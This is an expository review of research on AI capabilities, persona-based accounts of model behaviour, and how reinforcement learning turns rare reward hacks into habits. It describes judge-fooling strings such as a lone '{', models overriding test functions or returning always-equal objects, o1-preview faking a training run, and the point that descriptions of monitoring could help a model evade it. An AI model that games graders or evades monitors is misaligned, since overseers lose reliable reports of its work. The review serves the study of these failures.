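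Whole systems have now gone well beyond what people knew. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus to an extreme degree only briefly. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension. It also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on October 18 and had a version in the proof-checking language Lean the next day.

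The same announcement included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. This case may be more informative because most researchers believed the hypothesis and hundreds of papers assumed it, so a model that only imitated the literature would have rated it as probably true. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports progress on ten other long-standing problems and mentions an earlier disproof, from May, of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture.

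These proofs show that current systems are not capped at human level. But developers train leading models with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the proofs do not show which stage of training took the models past that level. The model might have found the new equation by combining techniques that different mathematicians had published, or by using an ability that it gained in pretraining but never needed for producing ordinary text. Reinforcement learning might also have taught it to search in ways that the base model would not. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, as many attempts and the same proof checker.

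Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a checker can reject every failed attempt. Breaking into software is similar, because an attacker can often run an exploit and see whether it works. There is no such quick test for deceiving a human reviewer, so the proofs are weaker evidence about how well a model could do that.

### Skill and inclination

A model's skill at defeating a safeguard is distinct from how often it tries. A model that attempts an exploit in one task out of 1,000 and succeeds half the time defeats the safeguard as often as a model that attempts one in one task out of 20 and succeeds 1% of the time. The ceiling argument conflates the two in its claim that an imitator misbehaves as often and as skilfully as its context implies. The evidence against a limit on skill does not show that the model is inclined to use that skill.

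*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes that a chatbot's inclinations come from characters the model learned to simulate. To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a model has to represent the people in them, with their goals and temperaments. The paper calls these simulated characters personas, and they include fictional people and AI systems. On this account, later training selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Each training example shifts the model's representation of the Assistant towards the sort of character who would have given that response.

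In one demonstration, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and began its private reasoning for it, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model then wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The model seems to have continued the reasoning as that familiar character would. The demonstration is a poor guide to how often Claude has secret goals, because the researchers supplied the premise that it had one. It does show how much an inclination can depend on context, which a malicious user may be able to choose.

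Marks and colleagues also cite work showing that training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave more broadly. A feature in the model that helped control this change was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. They conclude that dangerous behaviour in AI will probably look familiar and arise from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. This would limit how strange a model's motives could be, which would help defenders know what to look for. But a model with familiar motives could still be a highly skilled adversary, because it could have learned from every published security paper.

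Some characters in the text are deceptive AIs, from novels and from research papers warning about them. The worry that models will learn to behave as these texts describe is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the text about AI. For two models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one misaligned. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the article questions, but not those in the textbook questions.

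| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly affects models' answers. The evidence that stories about misaligned AI make models misaligned is more mixed. Random guessing would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean that the model became less sure what an AI would do. The added documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook questions. Filtering out discussion of AI is better evidence that such text causes misalignment, since it lowered the misalignment rate on both sets of questions, but documents about good behaviour had a much larger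 effect.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When told in the system prompt to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better after this training than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model represents it clearly. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effects survive RL with verifiable rewards.

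Text about AI safety can make a model better at evading safeguards, as well as more inclined to try. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help it infer when it is being watched. A model can also learn the recorded defences from defenders' papers, which may offset any advantage defenders have from knowing the recorded attacks.

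It is uncertain how far the persona account will hold. Marks and colleagues describe how a system could deceive without simulating a deceptive character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob does not know the answer, so a monitor looking for signs of a lying character could find none. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no persona, since RL can produce skilled, goal-directed play in chess and Go from a network trained without any human games. However, they had not found their account any less useful during 2025, even though developers greatly expanded post-training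 that year.

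## How does reinforcement learning turn a rare exploit into a habit?

A model can be able to cheat a grader but rarely do it. RL can make cheating common, but it works only with answers the model produces during training. The model has to sample an exploit, the grader has to accept it, and the update has to give it more weight than the other sampled answers. Experiments from 2026 measured these steps separately and help explain why exploits come to dominate some training runs and never appear in others.

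### One accepted answer in a group of eight

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a grader that awards 1 or 0, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives each answer's advantage over the group sampled for the same prompt as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

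The advantage is used as Ψ in the policy-gradient update. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, gives more weight to a success that is rare in its group. If one answer in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the successful answer's advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47.

| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
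|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 0 or 8 | No update | No update |

An exploit that is the only answer to pass on a hard prompt therefore counts more than four times as much as one that passes alongside five correct answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division for weighting questions unequally by difficulty. Without the division, the gap would be smaller, but the two exploits would still get 0.875 and 0.25.

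Hard prompts also produce many groups in which every answer fails, so the scores tie and there is no usable update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the prompts it classed as unlearnable produced a usable update on an average of only 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. If the grader accepted an exploit in a group where every other answer failed, the update would favour only the exploit.

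A model has to produce an exploit before RL can reinforce it. If the exploit appears once in 100 answers, about 8% of groups of eight answers will contain it. If it appears once in 10,000, fewer than 0.1% will. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found something close to a threshold in an artificial game. RL taught the model a new action if enough groups were likely to contain a success that used it, and otherwise strengthened the model's existing habits.

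### Which exploit takes hold first

When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often have a language model compare it with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether researchers can tell before training which of these weaknesses a policy will exploit. Their predictor, exposure, is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step:

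exposure = answers per step × share of answers that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

Each step in their runs used 256 answers, eight for each of 32 prompts. If 2% of the answers used a pattern and the judge accepted 60% of those, the pattern's exposure would be about 3.1 accepted answers per step.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with whole-number answers. The model almost never produced the 14 patterns they studied by itself, so they first taught it to do so through supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different percentage in each of three versions of the model. This let the researchers vary how often the model used a pattern without changing how vulnerable the judge was to it.

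Before RL began, the researchers tested each pattern on the judge with 471 problems to measure the judge's false-positive rate, and sampled the model 4,000 times to find how often it used each pattern. During RL, the judge supplied the only reward, while a separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to when the share of accepted wrong answers using one pattern rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up for two evaluations in a row.

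The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each and used seven judges in total. In 24 of them, four judges each graded a hard and an easy set of problems for all three versions of the model. Nine tested the other three judges on hard problems, and three were controls without the taught patterns. Exploitation began in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's false-positive rate for a pattern multiplied by the model's rate of using it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six of the 12 runs and the highest rate of use in two. In five runs, it had the highest exposure without being highest on either rate.

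The 12 runs started from only three versions of the model, and the patterns made up about a quarter of the SFT examples, far more than a developer would let in by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with just two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six runs.

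A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would learn to exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, yet the policy learned to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was only 93.3% accurate, but the policy exploited that model in just one run. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Ordinary answers hardly ever consist of a single bracket, so a normal accuracy test would miss this weakness. The policy never exploited a third judge, xVerify, which accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems.

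Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs, each with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might add after discovering it. Exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Two of the rules blocked the pattern that had won the original run, which delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The other two blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, and the original winner won again. Blocking the pattern that a grader accepts most readily may therefore do very little if the policy was already going to learn a different one.

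### Competition within the group

Exploitation began only on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight tries. An exposure of 1.92 could be enough on these problems, while some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation on easy problems, which the model had solved five to seven times. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven had exploitation only on the hard set, and none had it only on the easy set.

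The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, so the difference lay in what else was in the group. An accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems early in training, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Rejected exploits matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f and accepts a share q of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is roughly

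(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

If the judge accepts a pattern 40% of the time but only 20% of all answers, the pattern's average advantage is +0.5 and RL spreads it. If the judge accepts 64% of all answers, the average advantage is −0.5 and RL removes the pattern. Correct answers therefore protect against an exploit by raising the acceptance rate it is compared with. When Lyu and colleagues included this effect in their score, the score was slightly better than exposure at separating the patterns that took hold from those that did not. However, their hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources.

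*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same two quantities, how common a behaviour is after SFT and its average advantage, to predict how behaviours change during RL. Its equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions, using only measurements from before training.

The comparison within the group changes as training goes on, so one exploit can replace another. In two of the runs with just two patterns, "{" took hold first because the model used it more often, although the judge accepted it only 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86%. Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, which "Thought process:" still exceeded. It took hold 10 steps later in one run and 130 steps later in the other, and had replaced "{" by the end of both. A similar replacement occurred in a third run. In a fourth,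 the better-accepted pattern had already vanished from the model's answers and could not come back. Exposure before training predicts which exploit comes first, but the final result also depends on which exploits survive.

### How rare is too rare?

Before the researchers taught it the patterns, the model produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted all of them, that would be

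256 × 19 / 174,760 ≈ 0.028 rewarded exploits per step

By the time a pattern took hold in the main runs, between 234 and 804 answers using it had been rewarded. At a constant rate of 0.028 rewarded answers per step, reaching 234 would take over 8,000 steps, and reaching 804 would take nearly 29,000. The runs lasted 300 steps, and no exploitation began in the controls.

But the rate would rise, because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. If it doubled every 100 steps, an invented but plausible figure, the model would collect its 234 rewarded exploits in about 590 steps. The habit is hardest to establish at the start, when the rate is 0.028 per step. The model then produces an exploit only about once every 36 steps, and updates in between that favour other answers can make exploits rarer still.

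*Steering RL Training* describes a less artificial case of amplification, in which Qwen3-4B was given coding problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests with one of its own. Nobody told the model about this loophole or trained it on examples. Before RL, it used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of answers, or 0.23 times per step of 256 answers. At that rate, it would have made about 20 attempts in the first 80 to 100 steps. By then, exploits outnumbered correct answers in every run, and the trained models used the loophole about 79% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used a different learning rate and method of updating the weights, so their count of 234 is not a general threshold.

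The AI company Prime Intellect tested how rare an exploit can be and still become a habit in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the grader secretly gave extra reward for one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before RL | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
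| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but never safe. That conclusion goes further than the data, because even "Tuesday" started about 15 times as common as the 14 judge-fooling patterns combined. Adding a word to a story is also easier than finding a flaw in a test suite.

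Comparing whole training runs also makes the starting rate of exploits seem less decisive. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on coding problems and measured when exploits first made up at least half the answers. Models that began with more exploits sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per prompt could make them reach it sooner, since a larger group is more likely to include a rare exploit. Training on easy problems first could have the same effect, perhaps because it postpones the hard problems, where exploits face less competition from correct answers. These findings are compatible with the results on exposure, which mainly concern which of several exploits becomes most common within a run, while *SimHack* predicted when exploits would dominate under different training recipes.

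In one of their settings, the model could pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most programs that did so were ordinary mistakes, and programs with stored answers were much rarer, but the stored answers came to dominate. One program for counting the ways to colour a grid returned the right number for three grid sizes and zero for every other size, much like the Fibonacci lookup table.

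However, RL does not always make a rare exploit common. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and used RL to train Qwen 3 models on them. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, even though every description contained a hint about the problem's weakness. In one run, the gap between the weak grader's reward and a secure grader's rose about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from buggy programs that passed the weak tests without being written to exploit them.

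EleutherAI then trained the models with SFT on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since the two models were similarly good at finding exploits, the difference was in how readily they used them.

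How often a model tries an exploit seems to depend a lot on whether the prompt describes it or the model only knows it from earlier training, as well as on the model's family. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute described exploits in the prompt but asked the models not to use them. After RL, all four models used them in most settings. When the models had instead read about the exploits only in documents during earlier training, two Olmo models learned to exploit the graders during RL, but two GPT-OSS models did not.

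### How one prompt affects another

EleutherAI suspected that its Qwen models did not carry the habit of exploiting graders from one problem to the next. In principle they could, because a model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so an update for one prompt changes its answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) showed in *Wrong the Same Way* that sharing weights across prompts can either suppress or amplify an exploit.

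Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and the grader accepts that answer on a share u of the prompts. If the model's overall pass rate is v, the wrong answer scores 1 − v above average where the grader accepts it and v below average elsewhere. The average push is then

u(1 − v) − (1 − u)v = u − v

When u is 60% and the pass rate is 45%, RL makes the wrong answer more common, but if the pass rate later rises to 80%, RL makes it rarer. In a real model the prompts affect one another unequally, so the effect depends on how much of the model's tendency to give the wrong answer falls on prompts where the grader accepts it.

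Li and colleagues tested this with 64 multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the grader's error rate. Under GRPO with groups of eight answers, wrong answers' share of accepted answers fell by about 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. The share rose by about 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. In a related experiment, they gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference.

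They also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. The first made the grader reject the wrong answer that worked on every problem, and the second made it reject all the wrong answers that each worked on only one problem, so both fixed the same number of errors. The model's true accuracy ended up 38 points higher with the first repair than with the second at one learning rate, and 8 points higher at a lower learning rate.

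The result may explain part of the contrast between the coding experiments. The loophole in *Steering RL Training* worked on every problem, and a Qwen 3 model learned it within 100 steps. EleutherAI spread 26 exploits across its problems, so an exploit that fooled one grader would often fail on the next. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two projects differed in other ways. Li and colleagues also caution that their model is tiny, that they planted the wrong answers in its training, and that at high learning rates even answers accepted on only one problem became more common. In their setting, a shared error means an identical answer, but a language model could reuse a general method, such as storing the expected outputs, that produces different code for every problem.

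### Stumbling on an exploit and reasoning towards one

The calculation that gave over 8,000 steps assumes that the model finds exploits by trial and error, as the boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argued in 2025 that language models had started to reason about how they would be evaluated. For instance, the evaluation organisation METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tuned a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview wrote a script that copied an already trained model and added random noise to make it look as though training had taken place. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), more capable models were exploiting graders in more sophisticated ways by September 2026.

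Reasoning can raise both factors in exposure, because a model that thinks about what the tests check will try exploits more often and succeed in more of its attempts. If it tried an exploit in 2% of answers and half of those succeeded, its exposure with 256 answers per step would be about 2.6 from the start, nearly 100 times the figure for the model that had not been taught the patterns. This could also plausibly explain EleutherAI's result, where telling the models to look for exploits did what RL alone had mostly failed to do.

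A model that first finds an exploit by chance can also begin to reason about it explicitly during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train coding models on an incomplete test suite with three known weaknesses, and compared a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to the same task at different stages. At step 20, the model sorted a list properly. At step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and its written reasoning described this as a correct solution. By step 80, its reasoning included doubts about the trick. At step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would still pass the tests.

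Over the whole run, the share of programs that passed a complete test suite peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete suite rose to 86%. Beigi and colleagues questioned the model about a fixed set of solutions at each stage. The model became better at explaining how a program could fool the tests before it began exploiting them regularly. When the researchers blocked the weaknesses it had been using, it moved to others that still earned reward, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a single exploit.

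EleutherAI found a similar order in a follow-up that used SFT on exploits instead of RL: early exploits looked accidental, and later ones looked deliberate. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early on, 35 of 56 successful exploits had no such words in the reasoning, compared with 32 of 192 later. A monitor that looks for suspicious reasoning could therefore miss the first exploits that RL has a chance to reinforce.

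A model can make a habit of an exploit it found by accident, even without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played a series of text games and could remember the earlier ones. Three leading models often needed several games to discover an exploit, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. If developers trained a model on such sessions with RL, one discovery could lead to many rewarded exploits before the first weight update.

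## Can reinforcement learning find exploits the base model would not produce?

RL can amplify an exploit that a model already samples, even if rarely. It would be a bigger threat to safeguards if it could also lead a model to exploits the base model would never produce. Since 2025, researchers have debated the same question about correct solutions. Some think RLVR teaches models to solve new problems, while others think it only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. Their experiments did not count exploits, but much of what they found about reaching rare answers should apply to exploits.

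### What a model can produce in practice

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a language model gives every finite string some chance. In this strict sense, the base model's support includes every possible exploit, and RL cannot add any. (Developers often sample in ways that skip the least likely tokens, which rules out some strings.) But a string with a probability of one in a trillion trillion will never turn up in practice, so a useful definition has to specify how many samples someone can realistically draw.

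*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check. If each answer passes with probability s, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. An answer the model gives once in 1,000 tries has a 23% chance of appearing in 256 samples and a 98% chance of appearing in 4,096. If none of the n samples passes, s is probably below 3/n, which is about 1.2% for 256 samples. The claim that a base model cannot solve a problem therefore often means only that it succeeds less than about once in 100 tries.

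Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Drawing just k answers and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ would give 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average. The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased.

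### Where base models overtake their RL-trained versions

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to the American competition AIME. For coding and visual reasoning, they started with instruction-tuned models. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem.

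With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at k = 128.

A toy example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will usually solve only one, so average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 51%.

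Results on individual problems mostly followed the same pattern. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed, but it missed four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that RLVR makes models sample good answers more efficiently without giving them new ways of reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

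They suggest that this happens because nearly everything a language model could write is nonsense. Pretraining makes RL feasible by concentrating the samples on sensible text, but it also keeps them close to what the model already knows. A sample that departs far from this will probably fail, and RL will then make it less likely.

A model loses more coverage the longer it trains. In one of their runs, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 10.2% to 25.1% in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. By step 450, pass@1 had risen only a little further, to 28.3%, and pass@256 had fallen to 63.9%.

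### Longer training

Perhaps these runs were too short or too crude to find anything new. In response to this concern, researchers developed ProRL, a recipe for prolonged RL, and reported that it expands what a model can solve. It starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT on another model's reasoning. To keep the model exploring, it adds several measures to GRPO, including a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodic resets of that reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains why resets can help. In a similar long run, scores on programming problems suddenly dropped when the researchers continued training without a reset. They restored progress by making the current model the new reference and clearing the optimiser state.

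Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 answers per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model solved. The other five RL-trained models they tested at similar scale, with up to 14 billion parameters, also lost more questions than they gained.

Some of ProRL's large gains were entirely gains in reliability. On one graph-colouring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, including a harder graph-colouring task, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts. So RL sometimes let the model solve problems that the starting model could not solve in a practical number of attempts, but this was the exception.

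In a separate comparison, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either SFT or RL. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL model solved 41% and the SFT model 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 67%, the base model 63% and the RL model 55%. Unlike RL, SFT can train a model on solutions it would never have sampled.

### Lucky guesses and hidden gains

The larger k is, the more likely it is that at least one attempt reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has about a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.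 They report that, on this measure, RLVR does extend what models can solve in mathematics and coding.

Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the crossing. Yue and colleagues had already read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But they read the reasoning for only a few problems, and the objection about lucky guesses is strongest for the hardest questions and the largest k.

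In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this implies. RL commonly samples eight answers per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, about 10⁻¹⁵ short of 1. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it can hardly improve pass@256. It also concentrates probability on the answers the model already gives most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems too unlikely to be sampled. A model could therefore learn to solve new problems while its overall pass@256 falls.

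Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. They tracked 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of them at least once. By the end, it solved only 38 of them and failed on 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

With more samples, the base model would probably have solved some of the 265 problems too. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the model's ability had not changed between two equal batches of samples, five correct answers would all fall in the later batch about 3% of the time. Only three of the 70 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers, so most of the individual cases are weak evidence that the model's ability changed.

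Their second experiment is more persuasive. They updated the model only on problems where all eight answers had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks they used. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such groups, but their method gave each failed answer a reward of −1. This made common wrong answers less likely and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones that the model had not sampled. RL can therefore make an answer more common without rewarding it. If a grader rejected all of a model's usual attempts, the same process might make exploits it had not yet tried more likely.

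Showing the model a few solutions is a more direct way to reach unsolved problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled heavily to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. They ran SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary RLVR. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which the starting model had failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts.

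These gains did not come from RL alone, because the teacher's solutions added new material. The experiment does not separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of choosing harder problems, but it suggests that a small amount of imitation can get a model to produce an answer occasionally, which RL can then make common. Lyu and colleagues did much the same with exploits when they used SFT to teach a model patterns that fooled a judge. A published description of an exploit could have a similar effect if it ended up in the training data.

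### Agents that can look things up

In all of these experiments, the model answers without outside help. An agent can also run a search or a command, read the result and use it to decide what to do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, measure agents' success with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction. They distinguish efficiency, meaning more reliable success on problems that both the starting model and the RL-trained model can solve, from expansion, meaning success on problems that the starting model cannot solve.

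The second number matters because extra attempts cannot always replace extra rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search tool first has to find out who the director is, then search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't do this by searching, however many attempts it gets.

Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on the same 200 search questions, one by RL and the other by SFT on expert search records. They then tested each model on three sets of 100 questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of search where search was available.

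| Type of question | Solved before training | Gained and lost after RL | Gained and lost after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost | 5 gained, 0 lost |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 5 gained, 2 lost |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 5 gained, 1 lost | 3 gained, 7 lost |

On the questions with dependent searches, the RL-trained model scored 33.5% with one attempt, slightly behind its starting model's 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts and led 81% to 77% at 64. This is the reverse of the pattern in mathematics, where the RL-trained model leads at first and falls behind as attempts increase. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL does expand what agents can do.

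These numbers are too small to support that conclusion alone. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The SFT copy also gained five mathematics problems although its training included no mathematics, so differences of this size may arise by chance. The evidence for a difference between RL and SFT is stronger. Of the ten dependent-search questions that only one of them solved, RL solved nine, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The experiment used only one starting model and one search tool, and 64 attempts is a much weaker test than the thousands that Wu and colleagues used.

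RL did not teach the agent to search for longer, since both the starting model and the RL-trained one stopped benefiting after about two rounds. In the trained agent's successful attempts, the text that the starting model was unlikely to produce was mostly reasoning about search results, not the search terms. Zhai and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to strategies that the model already had. So even their argument that RL expands what a model can do relies on changing the probability of existing behaviour, which can be enough for expansion when success depends on several steps.

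### Many unlikely steps

Suppose a task takes six steps and a model has a 0.05 probability of getting each one right, independently of the others. It will complete all six with probability 0.05⁶, or once in 64 million attempts on average. If training on other tasks raises each probability to 0.5, the model will succeed once in 64 attempts. A tenfold increase in the probability of each step therefore makes the whole sequence a million times more likely.

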